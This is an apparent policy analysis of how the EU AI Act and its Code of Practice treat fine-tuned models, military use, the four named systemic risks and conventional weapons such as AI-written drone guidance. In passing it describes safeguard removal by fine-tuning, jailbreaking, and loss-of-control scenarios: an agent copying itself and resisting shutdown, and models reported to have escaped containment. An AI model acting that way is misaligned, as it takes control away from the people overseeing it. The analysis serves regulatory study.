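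Whether removing safeguards counts as a significant change is debatable. The Commission ignores safeguards when a developer disputes its model's classification, so a modifier could argue that it only removed refusals and the risk was already there. But signatories of the Code must describe how systemic risks differ between versions with different safeguards, which makes sense only if safeguards affect the level of risk. Taking safeguards into account fits the purpose of the rules better, because more people can do harm with a version that answers requests the original refused.

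The one-third criterion is only indicative, which partly addresses these problems. The Commission could decide that a small modification has significantly changed a model's systemic risk and treat the modifier as a provider. It says in the Guidelines that every case needs individual assessment. But a contractor that had relied on the Commission's question-and-answer page could fairly object, because that page gives one third as the specific condition.

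The other reply is that the original developer should prepare for fine-tuning. Under Measure 5.1 of the Code, signatories must put in place safeguards that are robust enough against "fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its rules), taking into account how they release the model. Their evaluations must test whether the safeguards hold up, and they must leave a safety margin in case someone gets around the safeguards or switches them off.

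How much this helps depends on who has the weights. A developer that offers tuning through an API can check the training data, test the tuned version and keep separate filters running on requests and answers. A ministry that holds a copy on its own servers can turn the filters off. Researchers have not found a dependable way to keep refusals intact when someone who holds the weights tunes the model, although removing dangerous material from the pre-training data appears to help. Under the Code, a developer that cannot make the remaining risk acceptable must restrict access to the model or keep it off the market.

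Measure 5.1 also assumes an opponent, but an army that tunes a model under a licence from the developer is a customer, and the developer may have agreed to let it remove some refusals. The contract then matters more than technical robustness. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the law firm's comparison of the draft and final Guidelines, says that developers will need to consider adding licence terms on modifications, such as a duty to share performance information. A defence ministry may not agree to such a term.

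### Who answers for a tune below the threshold

The original developer remains responsible for its own model, and if the model has systemic risk, that responsibility covers foreseeable changes by others. The Commission set the threshold because it considers that a developer cannot foresee the effects of modifications above one third, so it presumably expects developers to allow for smaller ones. A developer that releases weights should therefore assume that someone will tune the refusals away, and assess the risk accordingly.

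But the developer is not responsible for any particular fine-tune. It does not have to document the military texts that a contractor used or test the contractor's version. Signatories commit to making it easier for modifiers and users to report serious incidents, and to monitoring how people use their models, for example by watching software repositories and public forums. These methods would reveal little about a model on a classified network.

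The modifier has no obligations under the model rules either. For civilian uses, the rules for AI systems partly fill this gap. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that someone who changes a system, or uses it in a new field, may become its new provider if the change makes it high-risk. From December 2027, a company that tunes a model to screen job applicants will therefore face strict rules for the resulting system, however brief the tuning. A contractor that tunes the same model to rank targets for an army will not, because Article 2(3) exempts exclusively military systems from the Act. EU law therefore requires no assessment of a defence fine-tune below the threshold beyond what the original developer did in advance.

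The arrangement may be reasonable. Armies have their own testing procedures, and a developer's assessment of the untuned model with its safeguards removed may cover most of what a small fine-tune could bring out. But the arrangement works only if the developer has done that assessment, which it must do only if its model has systemic risk, and only for the risks it has identified as systemic.

### A ministry above the threshold

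A ministry is unlikely to fine-tune a leading model with as much as a third of the compute used to train it. It could more easily cross the threshold with a small model, such as one that runs on a laptop in the field, or with an open model whose training compute it cannot determine. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task many times and learns from its score, can also use far more compute than training on documents. The Commission expects more modifiers to cross the threshold as modifications use more compute.

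Even then, the rule would apply only if the ministry placed the modified model on the market, and a ministry that keeps the model to itself probably does not. In the April 2025 draft, the AI Office applied the modifier rule only to someone "who places the modified model on the market". The final Guidelines omit these words, but the condition still applies because it is part of the Act's definition of a provider. A contractor that tunes a model above the threshold and delivers it to the ministry as its own product has a weaker case that the rule does not apply, since it supplies the model to someone else.

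If the ministry did place its model on the market, for example by licensing it to arms companies, the military exclusion would not clearly help, because it mentions only systems. The ministry would have to rely on the sentence that protects national security competences, and it would have a better argument here than in most cases. The limit in recital 109, which the legislators intended as relief for modifiers, would work against it. The ministry would not have to summarise the original training data, but it would have to publish a summary of the data used for the modification, which consists of military documents. A court that looked at each duty separately, as the Court of Justice did with soldiers' working hours, could well exempt the ministry from that summary but still require a copyright policy.

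### The April 2025 draft and changes since

The Commission does not appear to have changed the rule since July 2025. Mayer Brown's July 2026 update still gives 10^23 FLOP as the criterion for general-purpose models, but it does not discuss modifiers. The AI Office has also published FAQs, including some on models that another actor has fine-tuned, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The Commission says in the Guidelines that it may revise its approach as technology and the market develop.

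Unlike the final rule, the AI Office's draft proposed fixed thresholds that did not depend on the original model's compute. A modifier that used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP would have had the ordinary duties of a model provider for its modification. If it used more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model with systemic risk, it would have had the duties for systemic risk as well. Orrick mistakenly describes the draft as already using a third of the original model's compute.

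The contractor in the worked example used 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, so it would have crossed the lower threshold. If it then placed the tuned model on the market, it would have had to document its modification and publish a summary of its military training data. Under the final rule, it is far below the threshold. The fixed thresholds also treated modifiers very unequally. Reaching the lower one would have taken about 4.6 billion tokens with a 120-billion-parameter model, but about 560 billion with a one-billion-parameter model.

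The draft was stricter with developers too. If a developer tuned its own model heavily enough, the result could have counted as a distinct model that needed its own documentation and risk assessment. This might have applied to a heavily modified version made for an army. The final Guidelines dropped this rule, and such a version is now always part of the original model.

The Commission also replaced the draft's presumption with an indicative criterion, and it left out the AI Office's earlier statement that it assumed no downstream modification significantly changed systemic risk at that time. Research on how easily tuning removes safeguards makes that assumption hard to defend, at least for models whose weights anyone can download.

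The final criterion omits a case that the draft covered, and the omission may matter more as models grow. In this case, the original model has no systemic risk, but the modification takes its total compute above 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities. The draft would have required the modifier to assess the systemic risks, because the original developer had never had a duty to do so. Suppose an open model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and a defence contractor adds 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP through reinforcement learning in simulated missions. The total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, but the contractor has added only a sixth of the original compute, which is below the one-third threshold. Under the draft, the contractor would have been the provider of a model with systemic risk if it placed the model on the market and could reasonably have known the original figure. Under the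 final criterion, it normally is not a provider, and no one has assessed the model's systemic risks. The Commission could still decide that the contractor has changed the model significantly, but the contractor would have no threshold for predicting that decision.

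## What the Code's four named risks cover of military capability

When a developer assesses the systemic risks of its model, including a version tuned for an army, it starts from four risks that the Code names. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, defines each of these "specified systemic risks" in a few sentences in Appendix 1.4. None of the definitions mentions armed forces, but they cover some military uses because they describe what a model could enable or do.

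### Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

The CBRN category covers the risk that a model makes a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack or accident possible. The definition gives two examples: the model could make it much easier for malicious actors to attempt an attack, or it could make the consequences much worse. Help counts at any stage, from designing "related weapons or materials" to using them.

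This definition would cover a model that helped engineers design a smaller nuclear warhead or helped a laboratory make nerve agent. Because it includes accidents, it also covers some lawful defensive work. Armies may keep small amounts of nerve agent to test gas masks and detectors. If a model's storage advice made a leak more likely, that would be a CBRN risk even without any intent to harm.

An artillery shell filled with conventional explosive is outside the definition. Missiles are harder to classify because the same missile may carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead. A provider assessing the risk of a nuclear attack would have reason to check whether its model helps with missile guidance, but it could ignore the same help if the warhead was conventional.

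Tests of a model's nuclear capabilities are also hard to design because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. The Code's examples of suitable methods include "proxy evaluations for classified materials", which are tests on stand-in tasks that need similar knowledge.

### Cyber offence

The cyber category covers "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure. The definition's examples of how a model could increase their impact include finding vulnerabilities (flaws that let an intruder in), writing code to exploit them and scaling up an attack. An army would be carrying out such an attack if it used a model to find flaws in the control software of an enemy's power stations and then shut down several stations at once.

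Breaking into one officer's phone to read his messages would normally fall outside the Code's definition of cyber offence, however sophisticated the method, because the attack is not large-scale. This exclusion has limited practical effect because providers test a model's abilities, not particular operations. A model that can find flaws in power station software can probably find them in phones too, so providers would learn much about one ability by testing the other.

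### Harmful manipulation

The harmful manipulation category covers the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets must be large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers". The Code does not define the second term, but it surely includes generals commanding military operations.

The definition would cover an army that used a model to run thousands of fake accounts urging another country's voters to give up a war. It would also cover one that used a model to write friendly emails, over several months, to convince an enemy general that his allies were about to abandon him.

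"Personalised targeting" here means adapting messages to a particular person, not choosing that person as the target of an airstrike. Using a model to find a general's house from phone records and photographs would not count, because no one would be trying to change what the general believes.

Read literally, the definition also covers ordinary ruses of war, such as using dummy tanks and false radio traffic to deceive enemy commanders, which international humanitarian law permits. Under the Code's recitals, signatories should resolve doubts about Appendix 1 in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk. A provider could reasonably dismiss help with dummy tanks, but it would be harder to dismiss a model that could reliably mislead a government about an approaching attack.

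### Loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals. The danger comes mainly from the model rather than its user, so it makes little difference whether the user is civilian or military.

If an AI agent managing an army's computer networks copied itself to other machines and kept running after its operators tried to stop it, that would clearly meet the Code's definition of loss of control. A loitering munition, a drone that circles an area until it finds something to attack, may strike without human approval and still fall outside the definition, as long as its operators can call it off. The definition also does not cover an officer who approves a model's suggested targets without checking them, because he could still refuse.

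If jamming cuts the munition's radio link, the operators can no longer stop it. But they may have planned for this, and the weapon may be doing what they programmed it to do. Most of the causes in the definition instead concern a model that acts against people's wishes. Whether the definition covers this case also matters only if the weapon runs on a general-purpose model.

### Whether an army is a "malicious actor"

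The CBRN and cyber definitions both mention lower barriers for "malicious actors", a term the Code does not define. Its list of possible sources of risk refers to the motivation of malicious actors "to misuse the model", which suggests terrorists, criminals and perhaps hostile states. A European army that uses a model lawfully, under a contract with the developer, does not fit that description well.

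However, the opening sentences of both definitions refer to attacks without specifying who carries them out, and a nuclear strike by an army is a nuclear attack. Malicious actors appear only in the next sentence, in one of two examples, and the other example, greater impact, does not depend on who the actor is. Under the Code's glossary, "including" introduces a minimum and not a complete list, and "includes" presumably works the same way.

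In 2023, the G7 group of large democracies published a code of conduct for AI developers, which influenced the list. Its wording also implies that states are covered, because it mentions lower barriers to CBRN weapons "including for non-state actors".

State cyber operations can also harm the EU market directly. In 2017, the NotPetya malware, which the British and American governments attributed to the Russian military, spread from Ukraine to companies across Europe, including the Danish shipping firm Maersk. A friendly army's operation could also spread beyond its target.

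Much depends on the provider, which writes the scenarios for each risk. Measure 2.2 requires only that their number and detail be "appropriate". A provider could describe a terrorist group and a hostile intelligence service without considering its own military customers. It would still measure many of the abilities those customers use, but it might overlook what could happen when they use them, such as malware spreading beyond its target.

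### Military uses that no definition names

Several common military uses are not among the Code's specified risks. The table shows the specified risk closest to each use and when it would cover that use.

| Military use | Closest named risk | When it would come under that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Making conventional explosives or missiles | CBRN | The weapon has a chemical, biological or nuclear warhead, or scatters radioactive material |
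| Guiding drones | CBRN | The drone carries or sprays such an agent |
| Selecting targets | Harmful manipulation | The user wants to influence decision-makers or a large population, not attack them |
| Intelligence fusion, which combines sources such as satellite images and intercepted calls | Cyber offence | The user is looking for weak points for a large cyber-attack |
| Advising commanders in battle | Harmful manipulation | Someone uses the model to mislead the commander deliberately |
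| Autonomous weapons | Loss of control | People can no longer reliably stop the model that runs the weapon |

The four named risks therefore don't normally cover the abilities that Anthropic tested in 2026, which were finding people and writing software to steer drones into vehicles. The Code mentions "other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities" alongside CBRN, but only as a possible source of risk. That mention is relevant when a provider looks for risks beyond the four.

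### How six risks became four

The Code's first draft had six types of systemic risk, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *EU AI Act in Action* (2024). Two were later removed, the automation of AI research and development and large-scale discrimination. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) dates the first draft to 14 November 2024 and the second to 19 December.

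The early description of cyber offence was also broader. Mondaq's *European AI Office Publishes First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* summarises the risk as arising from offensive cyber capabilities, such as exploiting security vulnerabilities. This summary lacks the final definition's focus on large-scale, sophisticated attacks. An intrusion into one officer's phone would have been easier to include under the earlier wording.

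The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) described its taxonomy of risks as non-exhaustive and likely to change as science and society changed. One recital stated that providers remained responsible for systemic risks as they emerged, even in the absence of specific measures. The drafters left this recital out of the final safety chapter. It would have supported the argument that providers must also consider conventional weapons.

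In its feedback survey (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2024), the AI Office invited participants to suggest additions to the main list of risks, asking which should have priority and allowing 500 characters for the answer. The only specific material it asked about was AI-generated child sexual abuse images and non-consensual intimate images. It promised to keep the answers confidential, so there is no public record of whether anyone proposed a category for weapons or military use. Neither the first list nor the final one has such a category, and the civil society groups that publicly criticised the third draft argued for other risks.

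The second draft made the list more binding. The first draft had a general commitment to "draw from" the taxonomy as a basis for assessing risks. The second would have required signatories to include certain "selected systemic risks", according to MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*. By the third draft, published in March 2025, the list had apparently shrunk to the present four. They appear in *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample company policy that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, based mainly on that draft.

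Parts of the two dropped risks remain in the final text. Its definition of loss of control mentions models that autonomously create or improve other models, and non-discrimination is one of the examples that providers consider when they look for further risks.

### The reasons for the four

Appendix 1.4 justifies the list in one sentence, which refers to the types, nature and sources of systemic risk in the rest of the appendix, and to "international approaches" under Article 56(1) and recital 110 of the Act. Recital 110 already contains much of the final wording. It mentions lower barriers to entry for CBRN weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, problems in controlling models, and disinformation that threatens democratic values.

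Most of the risk types in the Code's first draft were already in recital 110 of the Act, which closely resembles the G7 code of conduct. The law firm Freshfields nonetheless thought that they went beyond the Act and seemed to follow international sources such as the G7 code. Neither the recital nor the G7 code mentions conventional weapons, so drafters who worked from these lists had no precedent for including them.

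Recital 110 does not fully explain the choice of four risks, because it also mentions harmful bias, threats to privacy, and models that can control physical systems. The last of these is the closest the recital comes to autonomous weapons. The final Code treats control of physical systems only as a possible source of risk, and the drafters do not explain why it is not a named risk.

A statement by the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter suggests a reason. They assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties and wanted the Commission to apply those duties only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities", meaning the abilities of the most advanced models. The statement accompanies the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the chapter, *Safety & Security Chapter*. Discrimination fits this standard poorly because weak models can discriminate too. Weapons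 engineering might have met it, but Anthropic's drone tests came a year after the final text.

The chairs also wanted the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases. A two-year schedule would put the first review around July 2027, when the drafters could consider the newer evidence on weapons.

### What specified status adds

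Under Measure 2.1, the four named risks count as identified for every model with systemic risk, so a provider cannot decide that they are not systemic. The provider also compiles a list of other possible risks and decides which of them are systemic. The Georgetown University research centre CSET (2025) describes the four named risks as ones that providers must always assess.

The provider carries out a full assessment at least before it places a model on the market, and again when certain later changes require it. It does not have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, so if it sells an army a tuned version of an existing model, it can reuse much of its earlier work unless the tuning has made it outdated.

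For every risk it identifies, whether or not the Code names it, the provider must develop scenarios, gather information, test the model, work out how harm could come about and estimate its probability and severity. To decide whether a named risk is acceptable, the provider must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

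A provider might, for example, define three tiers for cyber offence. A model would reach the lowest by finding common flaws in small programs, the next by breaking into a simulated company network without help, and the highest by shutting down a simulated power grid. The provider would have to at least outline the safeguards it needs at each tier and estimate when one of its models will go beyond the highest tier reached so far. It would also have to give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework containing these estimates. If a defence ministry bought the model for offensive cyber operations, the AI Office would then know roughly when the provider expected that capability to improve.

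The Code does not automatically require anything similar for drone guidance. A provider could release a model that wrote far better drone software than its last one without crossing any tier, unless the provider had itself identified conventional weapons as a systemic risk.

A risk's specified status does not determine how strict its tiers are. CSET points out that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but must do so in advance, which makes it harder to move a threshold just before a release. A provider could still set its highest tier so high that no model would reach it for years. The Code requires providers to justify their tiers, so the AI Office could at least question such a choice.

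Some company frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which address whether a provider may advance its models' capabilities because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe system. In July 2026, the AI Office told signatories to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). A developer with defence customers might similarly cite a rival state's models as a reason to advance its own.

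Manipulation is probably the hardest of the four to divide into measurable tiers, because its success depends so much on who is targeted. At an earlier meeting, described in CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, the signatories discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios and forecast future capabilities. To assess military use, a provider would have to decide whether to test a model on ordinary volunteers or on people who resemble officers and ministers, because results from one group may be a poor guide to the other.

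The Code requires only signatories of its safety chapter to assess all four risks every time and set tiers for them. A company such as Meta, which declined to sign, must still assess systemic risks under Article 55. It could propose its own list of risks, but it would struggle to justify leaving out CBRN weapons or cyber offence, because recital 110 mentions both.

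## Conventional weapons and the Code's search for further risks

Point (1) of Measure 2.1 commits providers to search for risks beyond the four that the Code names. This is the main way the Code could lead a provider to test whether its model can help with explosives, missiles or armed drones. A provider has to assess whether its model can help with drone guidance only if the provider itself decides that conventional weapons are a systemic risk.

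### The steps of the search

Under the safety chapter published by the European Commission, the provider first lists risks that "could stem from the model and be systemic". It works from the five types of risk in Appendix 1.1, which are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must also draw on the Appendix's examples, which include major accidents, threats to critical infrastructure, loss of privacy, violent content and concentration of power, but no weapons.

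The provider must consider outside information such as research, forecasts and incident databases, what it knows about similar models, and problems found after release, including near misses. It must also consider relevant information from the AI Office and the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who help the Commission enforce the rules for general-purpose models.

The provider then analyses each risk on its list. Appendix 1.2 sets out three essential characteristics, which come from Article 3(65) of the Act:

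- the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities;
- it has a significant impact on the Union market;
- that impact can spread at scale across the value chain.

Six contributing characteristics, such as how quickly harm can occur, also inform the analysis. They can strengthen the case for treating a risk as systemic but cannot make up for a missing essential characteristic. Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of risk, including what the model can do, how it tends to behave, and circumstances such as how many people use it.

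Finally, the provider decides which of the listed risks are systemic. The Code has no scoring rule for this. The provider describes its process in its report to the AI Office and justifies its account of the systemic risks it found. Measure 7.3 does not expressly require it to list the risks it rejected.

### Wording that could cover conventional weapons

A risk only has to be possible to go on the initial list, and bombs and armed drones plainly threaten safety and public security. The evidence can also come from another company. Anthropic has published tests of how well models write drone software and reported users who tried to develop missiles and bombs with Claude. OpenAI and Google should consider those findings because they concern similar models. A provider of a leading model would therefore find it hard to justify leaving conventional weapons off its initial list.

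The most direct mention of weapons is in Appendix 1.3, which lists CBRN capabilities "and other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities" among the sources of risk. On a narrow reading, "such" limits the phrase to weapons comparable to CBRN weapons in destructive power. The word "proliferation" supports this reading, because diplomats mostly use it for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that carry them. But CBRN weapons already include nearly all weapons of mass destruction, so the phrase would add little beyond long-range missiles and very large conventional bombs. A broad reading would cover any weapon that a model helps someone acquire, but it would make "such" almost meaningless. Even then, weapons capabilities would only be a possible source of risk, and the provider would still have to find the three essential characteristics.

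Another source is "capabilities to control physical systems". This description fits a model that steers a drone itself better than one that writes a program to steer it, as the model did in Anthropic's tests.

The "offence-defence balance" is a better fit. It includes the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors who might misuse the model. Defenders often stop small drones by jamming the radio link to their pilots. A drone that recognises its target with its own camera can continue its attack without the link, so this guidance software weakens one of the cheaper defences.

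Two recitals guide signatories in doubtful cases. Recital (i) commits them to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and it emphasises this purposive reading because AI develops so quickly. Under recital (g), on the precautionary principle, signatories should extrapolate current trends in adoption and development when they identify risks. A provider therefore could not dismiss drone guidance merely because the drafters did not mention it, or because its current model still fails at the hardest tasks. But recital (i) also refers signatories to the Act's definition of systemic risk, so a purposive reading cannot replace the three essential characteristics.

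### A model that helps an armed group build guided drones

Suppose an armed group has consumer quadcopters and explosives but no good programmer. One of its members opens an account with a leading model and says he is working on a film. With the model's help, he gets software that picks out a vehicle in the camera image and flies the drone into it.

The risk belongs on the provider's initial list as a threat to safety and public security, and to critical infrastructure if the group might attack a power station. Besides weapons capabilities, several other sources of risk in Appendix 1.3 apply. The model can use tools, so it can test its software in a simulator and improve it. The group may find a way around the safeguards, and it can hide among a popular model's many users.

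**The risk is probably specific to high-impact capabilities, though this is arguable.** In the easiest of Anthropic's drone tests, software written by Opus 5 did much better than software written by Kimi K3, hitting the target in 80% of launches against 15%. But a group with a 15% hit rate needs about seven launches per hit on average, compared with a little more than one at 80%. If each drone costs a few hundred euros, a weaker model makes the attack more expensive without preventing it. Some groups could also adapt existing tracking software, and Anthropic did not compare its models with that option.

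The provider also has to decide how strictly to read "specific". The word probably doesn't mean that only the most advanced models can create the risk, because the Code lists harmful manipulation, and weaker models can write persuasive lies too. But it must require more than a risk that increases with a model's capabilities, because that is already a separate contributing characteristic. A sensible middle reading is that the most advanced models must make a material difference to the risk. Drone software seems to meet this test for now.

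The answer could change as other models improve. If a model that anyone can download matched Opus 5 but lagged behind the newest models, drone guidance would no longer be specific to high-impact capabilities. The risk could then fall outside the definition just as more people gained access to the capability.

**Conventional weapons risks could have a significant impact on the Union market in some scenarios.** Significant harm to safety or public security is enough, so the provider need not show a large economic loss. Destroying one parked car would not qualify, but an attack on an airport or a power grid would. Even unarmed drones can cause disruption. Copenhagen airport closed for several hours in September 2025 after reports of drones nearby.

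An attack outside the EU would usually, but not always, fail this test. When Houthi forces in Yemen attacked ships in the Red Sea from late 2023, many shipping companies sent their vessels around Africa, which lengthened an important trade route between Asia and Europe. A provider that considered only attacks on European soil could miss such effects.

Whether the risk is **able to spread at scale across the value chain** is arguable. The ability to write drone software spreads into the products that other companies build on the model, because those products may offer the same help, but one group's attack does not. Armed groups can also copy finished software from one another, although they are not part of the value chain in any ordinary sense.

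The wording favours a provider that rejects the risk, because the *impact* must be able to spread, not just the capability. But the effects of a radiological attack do not spread through software products either, and the drafters still named radiological weapons as a systemic risk. If wide access to the capability is enough for radiological weapons, it should be enough for guided drones.

There is therefore a good case for identifying the risk, but a provider could reject that case without obviously breaching the Code. The provider's best argument would be that a competent programmer or a weaker model could do the same work.

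### A model that helps an army select targets abroad

Suppose a European army runs a leading model on a closed network during an operation outside the EU. The model proposes people and buildings to attack based on intercepted messages and drone images, and officers approve or reject each proposal. Article 2(3) excludes the targeting tool, but on the literal reading the model's developer keeps its duties.

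The case involves the rights to life and privacy, so it might belong on the initial list as a risk to fundamental rights. But the Code's stated objective is to protect people against harmful effects of AI "in the Union". A provider could rely on those words to leave out harm to people outside the Union.

This case matches more of the risk sources in Appendix 1.3 than the drone case does, including invented information, unreliable performance, weak human oversight, processing of large volumes of data, and use of a model for tasks that do not match its abilities. Several of these would be present at once if a model misread a message and proposed the wrong house. However, matching many sources is not enough to make a risk systemic.

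Whether the risk from using models to find people is specific to high-impact capabilities is debatable. Anthropic found only a small gap between a leading model and Kimi K3 in estimating where Twitter users lived. With photographs, some leading models did much better than others, so the answer depends on the army's sources. The risk of choosing the wrong target is probably not specific to these capabilities, because a weaker model would probably make that mistake more often.

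The model would normally not have a **significant impact on the Union market**, because the strikes happen outside the EU and a model on a closed network has very little reach. An enemy might retaliate inside the EU, but the link to the model would be remote.

The result changes if a hostile army uses the model to choose targets inside the EU, such as power stations or railway junctions, because the harm then occurs on the Union market. Where the strikes land therefore matters more than whether the user is an army. A criminal gang could use the same ability to find a witness in hiding, or a foreign intelligence service could use it to locate an exiled journalist. Such cases, especially if numerous, would more plausibly have a significant impact than the European army's strikes abroad.

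The risk cannot spread at scale across the value chain, because one army has one copy of the model and nobody builds products on it. It could spread if arms companies built the model into targeting tools and sold them to many armed forces, but those forces' strikes would still need to affect the Union market for the risk to be systemic.

The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm and makes no exception for lawful harm, so the provider would have only a weak argument that a strike complying with the law of armed conflict is not harm. The provider does not need that argument, because the case already lacks two essential characteristics.

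The contributing characteristics give a more mixed picture:

| Contributing characteristic | Armed group's guided drones | Army's target selection abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Grows with the model's capabilities | Yes, on Anthropic's evidence | Partly, because better models find people more accurately but may make fewer mistakes |
| Grows with the model's reach | Yes, because more users can include more armed groups | No, because the army's copy is on a closed network |
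| Can cause harm quickly | Partly, because the group still needs drones and explosives | Yes, because a model can propose targets faster than officers can check them |
| Can trigger other risks | Yes, for example through a power cut | Possibly, through retaliation |
| Hard or impossible to reverse | Yes, when people die | Yes, when people die |
| Lets a few actors cause disproportionate harm | Yes | Arguable, because a small staff can direct many strikes but needs an army to carry them out |

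A provider that examined only the targeting case would therefore have good grounds to stop. But if a provider identified the risk that hostile users could find people inside the EU, it would have to test much the same ability, and the results would also show how useful the model is to the European army.

### What follows if a provider identifies the risk

The provider would analyse conventional weapons in the same way as the four named risks. Its drone scenarios might include an attack on an airport and one on a military convoy in the EU, and it could interview experts on explosives and air defence.

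Anthropic's drone tests would be a useful start but would probably not meet Appendix 3 on their own. The appendix requires evaluators to elicit at least as much capability from the model as the misuser in the scenario could, and to match the tools that users are likely to have. An armed group would have internet access and people to help, which were not available to the models in Anthropic's tests.

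The provider would also need independent external evaluators who know the field and how to test models, unless the new model is no riskier than one it already treats as safe. Few people know both weapons guidance and model evaluation, and some of them work under secrecy rules. If an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds no suitable evaluators, the provider may go ahead without them but must allow for the added uncertainty.

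Next, the provider would decide how much risk is acceptable. Because conventional weapons are not one of the four named risks, the provider could use other criteria under Measure 4.1 if tiers were unsuitable.

Tiers would suit drone guidance. A model might reach the lowest tier by writing software that usually hits a parked vehicle in a simulation, the next by writing software that hits camouflaged or moving vehicles, and the highest by producing a complete design that a beginner could build from shop-bought parts. Based on Anthropic's results, Opus 5 would have reached the lowest tier but not the next.

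Tiers would suit target selection less well, because the harm depends mainly on who uses the model, against whom, and how much its output is checked. A score for how well the model finds people measures none of these. A provider could instead require human review of every proposed target, or set a maximum error rate for a defined task.

The exception matters because the duties to outline safeguards and forecast progress apply only to risks with tiers. A provider that used other criteria would still have to justify them, add a safety margin, and show that tiers are unsuitable. Showing this would be difficult for drone guidance, now that a developer has measured it.

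If the risk were unacceptable, a provider could use safeguards the Code gives as examples, such as filtering requests and limiting access to vetted users. It could therefore block weapons work for the public and allow it for a defence ministry, provided it had also assessed the ministry's version.

### How the AI Office or the Scientific Panel could prompt a provider

Adding a fifth named risk would require a change to the Code, but the AI Office could act sooner by using the Code's existing search for further risks. If the Office published an analysis of AI-written drone software, every signatory would have to take it into account when compiling its initial list of risks. Signatories could still conclude that the risk is not systemic.

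Guidance on the three essential characteristics would probably have more effect, because a provider is most likely to rely on them to exclude conventional weapons. Under recital (i), signatories interpret the chapter in accordance with the AI Office's guidance on the Act. The AI Office could explain, for example, that a risk is "specific" to the most advanced models if they make a material difference to it, or that wide access to a capability satisfies the value-chain requirement.

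The AI Office could also ask a provider directly how it had treated conventional weapons and why, because Article 91 of the Act allows requests for information that a provider needs to show compliance with Article 55. A provider that had never considered these weapons would have to explain the omission. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned safety and security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release.

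The Scientific Panel has existed only since June 2026. At its meeting on 23 November, members discussed how to define the panel's first work on evaluations, cyber risk, CBRN risks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. These subjects include the Code's four named risks, along with evaluations and socio-technical risks, but not conventional weapons.

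But the AI Office invited members to propose topics for future work, so any member could suggest conventional weapons. After a special meeting in October, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped containment. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can also send the AI Office a formal alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. Evidence that European armed groups were using a model to guide drones would fit that description much better than evidence that an army was using one for strikes abroad.

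### What developers' published frameworks cover

Published frameworks give little sign that developers' searches for further risks have led them to conventional weapons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarises the framework the company must have under the Code. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for legal requirements and a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarises a framework that matches version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's. METR (2025) updated its sample framework for a hypothetical developer in August 2025, after the final Code came out.

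| Framework | Risks it covers | Any risk beyond the Code's four? | Conventional weapons or explosives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, governance framework (2026) | Cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control | No | No category |
| Anthropic, compliance framework (as described in July 2026) | Cyber offence, CBRN, sabotage and loss of control, harmful manipulation | No, if sabotage by a model counts as loss of control | None listed |
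| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (updated February 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Partly: automated research | None listed |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, misalignment, automated AI research | Partly: automated AI research | None in the summary |
| METR, sample framework (August 2025) | The Code's four | None named, but it has a step for identifying additional risks | No category |

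Automated AI research is only partly an addition, because the Code's definition of loss of control mentions models that create or improve other models.

Earlier frameworks from two other signatories, Microsoft and Amazon, followed a similar pattern. Both were published in February 2025, before the Code was final, and had thresholds for CBRN weapons and offensive cyber operations. Microsoft's also had one for advanced autonomy, and Amazon's had one for automated AI research. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that every policy METR studied in 2024 had capability thresholds, for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication and automated AI research.

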